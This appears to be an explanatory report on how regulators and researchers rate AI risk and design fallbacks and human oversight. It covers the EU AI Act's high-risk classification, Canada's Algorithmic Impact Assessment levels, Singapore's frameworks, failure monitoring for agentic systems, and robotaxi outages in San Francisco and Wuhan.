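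Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. To qualify, the system must do one of four things:

- carry out a narrow procedural task,
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed,
- look for patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result,
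- prepare the ground for an assessment.

The draft guidelines accept tools that classify documents or supply references to regulations, as long as the tools do not assess the case itself, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's commentary, *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

A system is therefore not exempt just because a human makes the final decision. If a recruiter chooses from the top ten applicants in a program's ranking, the program has still shaped the outcome. The ranking would probably also be *profiling*, the automated evaluation of people's personal characteristics, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A program that only converts CVs to a common format could be exempt. The provider itself assesses whether its system is exempt, but must document the assessment, show it to the authorities on request, and register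 the system.

Companies cannot avoid the list of high-risk uses by describing a product vaguely. If a provider markets a general-purpose system for every kind of task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising shows the system screening job applicants.

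The Commission can also add uses to existing areas of the list, and its criteria for doing so are the closest the Act comes to a severity-weighted rating. They include how widely the system is used, how autonomously it acts, whether a person can override it, how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, and whether those people can opt out. But the criteria have no weights, and they apply to a type of use rather than an individual system. The reversibility criterion is especially coarse because no outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights can count as easily reversible, whether it is a sprained wrist or a lost hand.

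### When the duties begin

None of these duties applied yet in early December 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and duties for AI in products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a company sells the first unit of a lift control before August 2028, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

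The classification guidelines are late too. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue them, but the draft appeared in May. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have adopted one by early December. The draft's examples may still change, and its treatment of machinery is already out of date.

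Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities will probably follow them, according to *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

### Is one label too coarse?

A lift door that could bruise a passenger and an AI that is supposed to stop a pressure vessel from exploding can both be labelled high-risk. Under the car standard, these hazards would be several levels apart. The label also means that one product can face all the duties while another with almost the same risk faces none. That gives companies a reason to spend money arguing about the classification instead of making the product safer.

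In the Act's defence, the label decides only whether the duties apply, and the duties vary with the risk. Oversight must be proportionate, accuracy and robustness must be "appropriate", and providers must consider each hazard's residual risk separately. The lift might need little more than a sensor and a stop button, while the pressure vessel might need an independent shutdown system and constant supervision. A yes-or-no test also avoids the problem of estimating a neural network's failure rate.

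This defence describes the law's requirements correctly, but it assumes providers can work out what is proportionate. A carmaker with a level D hazard knows which tests to run and which hardware failure rate to stay under. A lift manufacturer knows only that oversight must match the risk, and two careful manufacturers could reach quite different answers. Technical standards could supply the missing detail, but they are behind schedule. Proportionate duties also don't cover products just below the high-risk threshold, such as a connected thermostat that could endanger someone but needs no outside assessment.

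## How does a rating decide who approves and what backup exists?

Canada's federal government uses a score to set which safeguards a system needs, while the EU's AI Act has no such score. Departments that use software to make or support decisions about people must fill in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers give a level from I to IV, and the Directive on Automated Decision-Making lists what each level requires, including who must approve the system. The directive took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020.

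Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to simple rule-based software as well as AI, and a department cannot avoid it by having an officer make the final decision. It covers tools that screen CVs, and even a tool that only summarises an applicant's file for the officer who decides on eligibility. It does not cover spam filters or software that merely applies a legal age limit. About 97 institutions must comply. The tax agency and national security systems are exempt, although the government wants the security systems to follow as many of the rules as they safely can.

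### From 169 points to four levels

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an official guide last updated in May 2026, describes a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, in which riskier answers get more points.

| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, vulnerable groups, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
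| System | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs and keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, how long they last and how reversible they are | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, sources | 16 | 55 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 |

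The department divides its points by 169. A result of up to 25% gives Level I (little or no impact), 26–50% gives Level II (moderate), 51–75% gives Level III (high), and above 75% gives Level IV (very high). Suppose a department builds a system that recommends whether to grant a disability benefit, and the department's answers about it add up to 88 points. That is 52% of 169, so the system is at Level III.

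Questions about data can add up to 55 points, more than the 52 available for the system's impact. A system with the highest possible scores for impact and type of decision, and zero for everything else, would have 60 points, or 36%. This puts it at Level II, which the directive associates with moderate effects that are probably reversible. Severe harm alone therefore cannot bring a system to Level III. A real system is unlikely to score zero on everything else, though, because software that can seriously harm someone's life usually handles sensitive personal data as well.

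### What each level requires

The Government of Canada last amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The table gives the main requirements from the government's consultation draft for that amendment, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
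|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The system may decide; people check its quality and can override it | Same as Level I | A person decides | A person decides |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Staff training | How to use and explain the system | Same as Level I | Also how it works technically, with regular repeats | Same as Level III |
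| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

*Directive* (Mabkhout, 2026), a legal analysis of the amended version, confirms that a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms the numbers of experts. The rows on training and approval come only from the draft.

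The most important change is at Level III, where oversight becomes human-in-the-loop. The benefit system could refuse an applicant by itself at Level II, but at Level III an officer would have to review its recommendation and make the decision. In either case, a refused applicant would get the reasons, including the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used it.

As the level rises, approval also moves further from the people who want the system. At Levels I and II, the assistant deputy minister, the senior official in charge of the programme that will use the system, approves it, so the programme is approving its own software. At Level III, the department's top official has to agree, and at Level IV the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, decides. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the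 amendment replaced, required no approval at Levels I and II.

Peer reviewers check the department's own answers. They normally need at least five years of relevant experience. They start by comparing the questionnaire with the evidence, and if they find discrepancies that call for an updated assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. At Levels II and III they produce one joint report, while Level IV requires at least two independent ones. The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, so their independence depends on how carefully it handles conflicts of interest.

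The rules on backup are much less clear. The 2023 text required recovery strategies and continuity plans at the higher levels. The 2024 draft dropped this requirement, and Mabkhout does not list it among the requirements that currently vary by level. But the peer review guide still lists contingency plans among the documents that reviewers should get for Levels III and IV. A department would be wise to write a contingency plan even if the directive no longer requires one.

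Even the old requirement covered only times when the system was unavailable. If the benefit system stayed online and wrongly refused hundreds of people, the department would not have had to switch to manual processing under it. For wrong decisions, the directive relies on monitoring, human overrides and appeals. The draft also proposed that departments record complaints and overrides and use them to correct the system, which would at least help them notice when they needed a backup.

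### Earning a lower level

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risk. A department that earns at least 80% of these points, meaning 62 or more, may take 15% off its risk score.

The benefit system's 88 points would then become

88 × 0.85 = 74.8

or 44% of 169, which puts it at Level II. An officer no longer has to make each decision, and the head of the programme can approve the system without going to the deputy head. Further up the scale, a system with a risk score between 76% and 88% drops from Level IV to Level III and no longer needs the approval of ministers.

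A reasonable argument for the discount is that it gives departments an incentive to test their data for bias, keep audit trails and set up appeals while they can still change the design. If careful and careless projects always got the same level, some departments would probably do the minimum.

But the discount treats very different measures as interchangeable. Some of the points are for protecting privacy, for instance by removing names from data. That reduces the damage from a leak, but it doesn't help anyone notice that the system has misjudged a disabled applicant. It is hard to see why privacy protection should count towards removing the officer who might notice. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department could qualify for the discount without consulting anyone. Carmakers avoid this problem by leaving a system's own safeguards out of the rating.

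The cut-off is also abrupt. The benefit system stays at Level III with 61 mitigation points and falls to Level II with 62, and points beyond that make no difference.

Under the government's rules, carrying out the measures that a level requires does not lower the level. Only a new assessment can change it. However, departments must repeat the assessment before launch anyway, to check that it matches the system they built. Measures they have adopted in the meantime could presumably earn the discount then.

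### When the department does not know

A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for the risk questions, not knowing the answer makes the system look safer.

The difference can change the level. Suppose four of the benefit system's 88 points come from its effect on people with unusual disabilities, an effect the department has not studied. The department then records 84 points, or 49.7%, which puts the system at Level II without any discount. Shinde and colleagues' proposal for self-driving lorries does the reverse, giving a fallback with few tests a worse class than its raw success rate suggests.

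The rule makes some sense at the start of a project, because choosing the highest score for every unknown answer could put almost every early design at Level III or IV. The second assessment should then replace guesses with facts, and peer reviewers can challenge whatever is still missing. But peer review starts only at Level II, so nobody outside the department has to check a system rated Level I only because answers were missing.

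A better rule would be to calculate the score twice, once with the lowest option for every unknown answer and once with the highest. If both scores gave the same level, the unknown answers would not matter. If the levels differed, the department could apply the stricter one until it found the answers. This would take very little effort and show which unknowns are worth investigating.

### How much the directive has changed

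Mabkhout counted only 32 published assessments in 2026, although departments must publish one for every system the directive covers. The government's public AI register listed more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. The rate of compliance is unknown, because the register includes projects still at the idea stage and many of the other systems probably don't help make decisions about people. Still, Mabkhout's conclusion that the directive has had a fairly limited effect so far seems fair.

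Enforcement is mostly internal. The Treasury Board can use funding to pressure departments, but Mabkhout points out that the directive gives people affected by a decision no concrete remedy if a department ignores it. Those people can still challenge the decision itself.

Mabkhout also objects that the directive does nothing specific about automation bias. The directive requires a human decision at Levels III and IV, but an officer who approves whatever the software recommends would satisfy that requirement. The higher level would then protect applicants less than the table suggests.

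*AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a submission from the advocacy group AIGS Canada, calls for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and compulsory safety cases. The group wants safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. That would be excessive for a tool that summarises application forms, but the government could easily limit the burden by using the directive's four levels, for example by requiring a safety case only at Level IV.

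### Two questions in Singapore

Singapore's privacy regulator offers companies a much simpler method in its 2020 framework, which distinguishes the three positions a person can have in relation to the loop. A company rates the probability and severity of harm each as high or low, which places the use in one of four boxes, and then decides how closely people should be involved. The framework is voluntary and doesn't use a points system.

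One of its examples is an online shop that wants to recommend food products automatically. The shop defines harm as a recommendation that does not match what the customer wants. The severity is low because customers still decide what to buy. The probability depends on how good the software is, but it doesn't affect the result. The shop therefore lets the software make recommendations without human oversight and reviews that choice regularly.

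The rating depends heavily on how the shop defines harm. If it considered customers with a nut allergy, a bad recommendation could be dangerous, particularly if the shop described the product as suitable for them. The shop might then exclude unsuitable products with a fixed filter and leave the other recommendations automatic. Canada's questionnaire makes missing such a harm less likely because it has 20 questions about impact alone.

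The regulator also wants companies to consider whether the harm is reversible, whether people can get redress, and whether a person can feasibly take part in the decision. Grab could leave people out of ride matching only because it is both too fast to review and unlikely to do much harm. High-speed trading is also too fast for human approval, but a failure there can be ruinous.

If human approval is infeasible and the possible harm is severe, a company needs another safeguard. For safety-critical systems, the regulator recommends letting a person take control, with enough information to make a meaningful decision, or making sure the system can shut down safely if human control is impossible. This connects the rating to a backup more directly than Canada's directive does, although the framework leaves the details to the company.

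### How much the AI influences the decision

A severity score leaves out how much weight people give to the AI's output. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) propose rating this separately, using a matrix adapted from an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices. They rate *influence*, which is how much the output counts compared with other evidence, and *consequence*, which reflects how severe and likely the harm from a wrong decision is and how easily someone could detect the error beforehand.

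| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Medium influence | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| Low influence | Low | Low-medium | Medium |

They apply it to three cases:

- A bank uses AI to recommend whether to approve loans. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. A loan officer has the final say, and people can suspend the system if they find bias.
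- A school uses AI to identify students who might drop out. Influence is high and consequence is medium, so the risk is medium-high. A teacher or counsellor reviews each prediction before acting on it.
- A clinic uses AI to schedule appointments. Influence is medium and consequence is low, so the risk is low-medium. The software runs by itself while staff watch for anomalies.

Under the matrix, an organization can reduce the risk without changing the AI. If the school used the prediction as one piece of evidence among several, the prediction's influence might fall to medium and the risk might fall too, but only if the staff really considered the other evidence. The US military's software table has a similar structure.

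Nobody has tested whether the proposal leads to better decisions. It is also unclear about medium risk, which it places under two kinds of oversight, approval of each output and general supervision. Kandikatla and Radeljić are inconsistent about loans too. In one passage they recommend that a person review each credit decision, but in their worked case they require the stricter arrangement, in which people also control whether and how the bank uses the AI.

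A more serious problem is their advice that safety-critical manoeuvres by self-driving cars, such as avoiding a collision, need human confirmation or strict human authority. A car may have less than a second to brake, so waiting for confirmation could cause the accident the oversight was meant to prevent. Asking the feasibility question from Singapore's framework would expose this mistake, so any scheme that translates a high risk into human approval should include it.

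### Approving an agent's actions

Rating a use as a whole is harder when an AI agent can do many things. An agent that handles customer complaints might look up an order, write an email, issue a refund and delete an account in one task. Most of these steps are harmless, and a person who had to approve all of them would soon stop reading carefully.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a separate framework for such agents in January 2026. It recommends that companies assess the risk in advance, based on what data and tools the agent can use and whether its actions can be reversed. They should then limit the agent's powers and set checkpoints where a person must approve the next step. For example, the complaints agent could look up orders freely but would need permission to delete an account. Like the 2020 framework, this one is voluntary.

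This approach puts human attention where it is likely to do the most good, and it uses reversibility to help decide which actions need approval. For example, a company can let an agent archive an account without approval if staff can restore it within a month. However, the company has to anticipate which actions are dangerous, and individually harmless actions can add up to harm. An agent that may issue refunds of up to €20 without approval could issue thousands of them overnight, so the company would also need to limit the total amount and number of actions.

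### Rating each failure as it happens

Companies can also rate failures once a system is running. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that assigns each problem one of four levels, adapted from the US military standard. Four of the five researchers work for the company Reins AI.

| Level | Type of failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
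| L1, catastrophic | Undermines the whole process | Stop automated processing and escalate at once |
| L2, critical | Gives materially wrong results or misses something significant | A person reviews the result before anyone relies on it |
| L3, marginal | Gives worse but usable results | People check samples from time to time |
| L4, negligible | Has very little effect | Software deals with it, or it waits |

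They tested the method on an AI system for auditors that was supposed to look for bills a company had failed to record. The test used invoices, bank statements and other documents from 120 fictional companies, with ten documents for each. For 100 of the companies, they also made a second set with one deliberate error, such as a wrong total or a date out of sequence. The system processed all 220 sets.

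The system was unfinished, and the researchers knew about two serious defects. It treated every document as an invoice, so it looked for invoice details in bank statements and shipping papers. The part meant to compare documents with each other received nothing to compare and passed everything.

Automated checks produced 10,453 findings. The method rated 10,210 of them L3 and left those to automated tracking. It rated the other 243 L2 and sent them to people, which cut the number of findings for human review by a factor of 43.

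Of the 243 findings, 220 came from an error in the test software, not from the AI system. The software had counted hidden files created by Apple computers, so it expected 20 documents per company instead of ten and reported missing documents in every run. The other 23 findings reflected the system's own behaviour and came from runs in which it had extracted unusually little information compared with the others.

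The severity levels also depended on the type of check, not on the consequences of each finding. For example, every failure to match extracted details to their source was rated L3 because the researchers had given that check a suggested level of L3 in advance. So the small share of findings that reached people mostly reflects how the researchers set up the checks. They did not compare the levels with auditors' independent judgements. Their full method includes probability and exposure, but they used severity alone because a single artificial test could not supply realistic values for the other two.

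### The errors nobody could see

Boston and colleagues expected their checks to give different results when a set of documents contained an error. But the findings about how the AI system treated documents looked the same for the clean sets and the ones with planted errors, and the system reported no errors in any of them.

This is because a system that reads every document with the wrong template produces the same complaints whether or not an invoice total is wrong. Boston and colleagues expect other defects to hide fewer errors. For instance, if a system failed only on very long documents, checks might still catch errors in the short ones.

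They conclude that companies should start monitoring early, because the first findings show which parts of a system need repair. This is sensible, and their own checks pointed to the faulty template. They predict, but have not yet tested, that repairing it would cut the related findings from about 46 per run to almost none and let checks for individual errors start working.

Rating findings one at a time can hide a serious fault that they have in common. An auditor relying on this system would have missed all 100 planted errors, and missing significant findings is part of the definition of L2. But the template fault that helped cause this appeared as 10,057 separate findings at L3. Each one looked minor, and the method sent none of them to a person.

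The method's rules would have helped if the researchers had followed them in the test. L3 findings are supposed to get occasional human review, but in the experiment they got only automated tracking. About 98% of them came from the same check, so someone who looked at even ten would almost certainly have seen the pattern. Grouping findings by cause before rating them, which is a step in the full method, would also work.

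### A system, a use or an event

The three schemes rate different things, so a company or department could use them together. Canada's questionnaire rates a system before launch, and the result determines who must approve it. Singapore's 2020 matrix rates a particular use, which matters because the same language model might recommend recipes in one product and medicines in another. Boston and colleagues rate events, so only their scheme can trigger a response to a particular failure.

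For the disability benefit system, the system rating given before launch would determine whether an officer makes each decision. An event rating could then send a case back to an officer if the system had skipped a medical report, or stop all automatic refusals if it had skipped hundreds of reports. Without the event rating, a system at Level II could keep making the same mistake until enough applicants complained. The system rating is also needed because otherwise nobody would have decided in advance how many officers to keep available for the cases that come back.

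However, a low number of severe events should not be a reason to lower the system's level. The audit system's checks found few severe problems even though it missed every planted error. Before a department gives its benefit system more freedom because the monitoring results look good, it should plant errors in test cases and count how many the monitoring catches.

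## What must a fallback plan do when the AI fails?

Once a rating calls for a backup, someone still has to design one. A fallback plan has four steps:

1. Detect the failure.
2. Hand control to a person or another machine, or degrade, which means carrying on with fewer functions or at a lower speed.
3. Reach a safe state, in which the failed system can do no further harm.
4. Recover, which includes finding the cause and deciding when the system may run again.

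The first three steps have to fit into the time between the failure and the harm:

time to detect + time to hand over + time to reach a safe state < time until harm

Suppose a heater's software fails with the heating element on, and the casing would take four minutes to get hot enough to start a fire. A thermal cut-out that reacts within 30 seconds leaves plenty of time. If a car's steering software fails at 108 km/h (30 metres per second), the car may leave its lane in about one second. A person who is reading can't take over that quickly, so the backup has to be a machine that is already running.

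A fallback plan needs separate rules for recovery. If a heater's safety cut-out resets itself as soon as the heater cools, the faulty software can overheat the heater again, so some cut-outs keep it off until a person resets them. When software has wrongly refused people benefits, recovery also includes finding those people and paying them.

### Safe when off, or safe only after stopping

Engineers call a heater *fail-safe* if switching it off makes it harmless. A car at speed has to be *fail-operational*, meaning it can still steer and brake for a while after something breaks. This is much more expensive because the car needs a second set of essential parts with its own power supply. How long this backup must work depends on the route. Reaching a hard shoulder might take ten seconds, while getting out of a long tunnel might take minutes. Slowing down helps, since halving the speed cuts the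 braking distance to a quarter.

Whether a state is safe also depends on where the system is. A stopped car is fairly safe in a car park and dangerous on a fast road. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped across Wuhan, some of them in the middle of the road. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger stuck on an elevated ring road, whose 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Nobody reported injuries, although videos showed other vehicles running into some of the stopped cars.

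Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost their link to Baidu's central system. If so, they may still have been able to see and steer, and a better fallback could have let them pull over by themselves. A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for self-driving vehicles nationwide (Gioino, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, 2026).

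### A simple guard for a complex system

Nobody can test a neural network in every situation, but engineers can put a much simpler guard around it. The guard checks each action the AI proposes against a limit that people can write down and test. If the action would break the limit, the guard blocks it or switches to a controller that is less capable but well understood. A thermal cut-out and a spending cap on an AI purchasing agent are both guards of this kind.

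The guard has to step in while the basic controller can still prevent the harm. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its backup brakes need half a second to respond and then slow it by 6 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) ≈ 43 metres

The guard must therefore start braking while a stationary obstacle is still at least 43 metres away, whatever the AI is planning. An engineer can check this rule by hand without knowing how the AI works.

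But a car's guard also has to distinguish a pedestrian from a cloud of steam or a plastic bag, whereas a heater's guard only measures temperature. If the guard brakes hard for everything its sensors pick up, the vehicle behind may run into the car. If it uses a neural network to recognise obstacles, it is no longer simple and may make the same mistakes as the system it is guarding.

Suppose the driving AI misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and so does the guard. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million cases. But if the two networks were trained on similar images, the guard might miss half of the pedestrians that the AI misses. Both would then miss the same pedestrian once in 2,000 cases, which is 500 times as often. Testing them separately would not reveal this common-cause failure, because each would still miss one pedestrian in 1,000.

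Engineers can reduce the overlap by giving the guard different sensors and training data. They can also give it an easier task, such as checking whether the road ahead is empty without identifying what is on it. False alarms do less damage if the guard's first response is to slow down gently. Even so, a guard that has to interpret a street will probably never be as trustworthy as a thermal cut-out.

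### The UN rules for self-driving vehicles

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must use a safety case, tests and continued monitoring on the road to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk. The January draft required the system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to an earlier Connected Automated Driving report (2026).

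Some automated driving features need a *fallback user*, a person who must be ready to take over when the system prompts them. The fallback user may have fallen asleep, so the car must still be able to handle the failure itself. Other features have no fallback user, and the car must always handle the failure itself. When the car cannot continue, the goal is to reach a *mitigated risk condition* (called a minimal risk condition in older texts), which is a stable state with a lower risk, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder.

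One weak point is how safe the stopping place must be. SAE pointed out in *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) that manufacturers would not have to report a vehicle that reached a minimal risk condition (MRC) in an unsafe place, and that the draft did not define an unsafe place. SAE made this criticism in April, and it may not apply to the final text, because negotiators amended the fallback requirements before the June vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also records that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This allows different designs, but approval authorities will have to judge whether each fallback is good enough.

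The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. United Nations (2026), a formal notice dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It will not bind robotaxi companies in the United States, which is not a party to the underlying 1958 agreement. A parallel text is meant for countries like the US, but they have to write it into their own law before it applies.

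### The San Francisco blackout

The best-documented failure of a robotaxi fallback happened on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of cars in the area. The times below come from Waymo's filing to its state regulator (Waymo, 2026) and from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, which quotes the mayor's messages to the company.

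| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights fail, and the cars cope well |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for human help rise far above normal |
| 17:46 | The mayor reports that a Waymo car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

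Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time driving in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some reports mistakenly give the number of stops as the number of stalled cars, which they put at more than 1,500. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the other cases, at least 63 times according to SFCTA, the county transport authority. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

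SFCTA also reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the head of the city's emergency department told a hearing that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

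Waymo says its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to its 23 December blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and it waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Waymo did not cancel trips at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. It apologised for its poor communication with the city, but told the regulator that the event raised no safety issues that the new rules needed to address.

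Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called it an "operational management failure" in an interview with Fortune (2025). He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars got into trouble, and worried about what would happen in an earthquake.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith says that a car that just pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably doesn't belong at automation level 4, because it depends on a person to get out of trouble. Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard of safety. Smith also suspects that robotaxi companies manage their queues badly. Some of the stuck cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the software treats every car separately.

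The two sides agree more than they seem to. The driving software handled most dark signals, and Koopman did not blame it either. The backup failed. Waymo's claim that there was no safety issue for the regulator is hard to reconcile with an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late.

The blackout was also a common-cause failure. It darkened the traffic lights, which triggered the cars' requests for help. It disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and cut power at Waymo's facilities. It also jammed the streets, which probably slowed the crews sent to retrieve cars. The surge in requests delayed answers on the emergency hotline as well.

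### When every car asks for help at once

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The company would not tell the city how many cars there are per assistant, or how long its cars had blocked traffic. An example with invented figures still shows how a team large enough for an ordinary day can fall behind within minutes.

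Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road and 20 assistants on duty. A car normally drives for an hour between requests, and an assistant needs one minute to answer each request. About 13 requests arrive per minute, so about 13 assistants are busy and cars rarely wait.

Then the traffic lights fail, and each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. If nobody had to wait, each car would make a request every 11 minutes, which adds up to

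800 / 11 ≈ 73 requests per minute

The assistants can answer only 20. The queue grows until so few cars are still moving that they make only 20 requests per minute. At that point, 200 cars are driving, 20 are getting help, and the other 580 are standing in the street. Each of them waits

580 / 20 = 29 minutes

About 360 cars would be waiting after the first ten minutes, so managers would have very little time to call in more staff. Doubling the team to 40 would eventually cut the wait to nine minutes, which is still long enough to hold up an ambulance. To keep up, the company would need at least 73 assistants, nearly four times the usual 20.

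Reducing the number of requests works much better. If the cars could cross nine out of ten of these signals without asking, about eight requests would arrive per minute, and the original team could easily answer them.

### What has changed since

Waymo mainly chose to reduce the demand on its remote staff. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so cars don't need to contact remote staff at dark traffic signals, as one of its directors explained in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). An automatic alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. According to SFCTA, the company has given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

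The drawback of this solution is that it removes a human check in unusual conditions. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic at some junctions, and a car that no longer asks for help at a dark signal has to interpret the officer's directions on its own. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update in November 2026, partly because they had trouble at junctions where people were controlling the traffic.

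California has also tightened its rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes regulations that require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. They also let local officials close an area to self-driving vehicles, and companies then have two minutes to direct theirs out. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

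These rules should prevent another 53-minute wait on the phone, but an order to leave won't help if the car can't move. The state also sets standards for training remote staff, though its announcement includes no minimum number of them. The state can limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it, and could use this power to keep the number of cars in proportion to the number of people available to help.

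Waymo's cars have caused jams in San Francisco for other reasons since then. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that some ran out of charge and blocked traffic over the Fourth of July holiday. On 18 November, the company paused its service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Better handling of dark signals would not have prevented either problem. Companies should therefore also plan for many cars stopping at once, whatever the cause.

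### What to write into the plan

A higher severity rating calls for a more detailed fallback plan. A song recommender that fails can simply go offline. For a system whose failure could seriously hurt people, the plan should specify what triggers the fallback, its time limits and capacity, how it stays independent of the AI, and how it will be rehearsed.

The trigger is a measurable condition that starts the fallback without a debate. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests rose far above normal. It could have set a rule to stop accepting passengers once, say, 20 cars had been waiting for more than two minutes. The trigger should not depend only on the AI's own error reports, because a system can fail without reporting anything, as the audit system did when it missed all 100 planted errors.

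Each step also needs a time limit and a default action for when the time runs out. A robotaxi that gets no answer within a minute could look for somewhere to park if it can move safely. If an officer doesn't decide on a disability benefit by the deadline, the applicant could receive a provisional payment.

Planners should base fallback capacity on the largest number of failures that could plausibly happen together, not on the daily average. Suppose the benefit system handles 2,000 applications a week and the officers can handle 200. If the system is off for two weeks, 3,600 applications pile up, and the officers need another 18 weeks to clear them, even if the repaired system takes all the new ones. If the department can't afford more officers, it could rank the applications by urgency or keep a simpler program ready.

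To check that a backup is independent of the AI system, engineers can list everything the two share, such as electricity, mobile networks, sensors, training data and staff. They can then remove each item in a test and see what still works. A remote team is a poor backup when the connection is lost, which may be what went wrong in Wuhan.

Rehearsals show whether the other parts of the plan are realistic, and they should include the outsiders whom a failure would affect. Smith points out that in late 2024, a year before the blackout, a US government advisory committee recommended planning for such emergencies. San Francisco's supervisors have since asked Waymo to develop joint emergency plans with the city. A drill could begin with dozens of calls to the hotline while hundreds of simulated cars request help, and continue until the streets are clear and someone has decided that the service may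 restart.

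## When does human override prevent harm?

Many fallback plans end with a person taking over. Some ratings also assume it, as when a good controllability score lowers the rating of a fault in a car. But a person can only prevent harm if five conditions hold:

- They notice that something is wrong.
- They understand it well enough to choose the right response.
- They have enough time.
- They have the authority to act.
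- Their action works.

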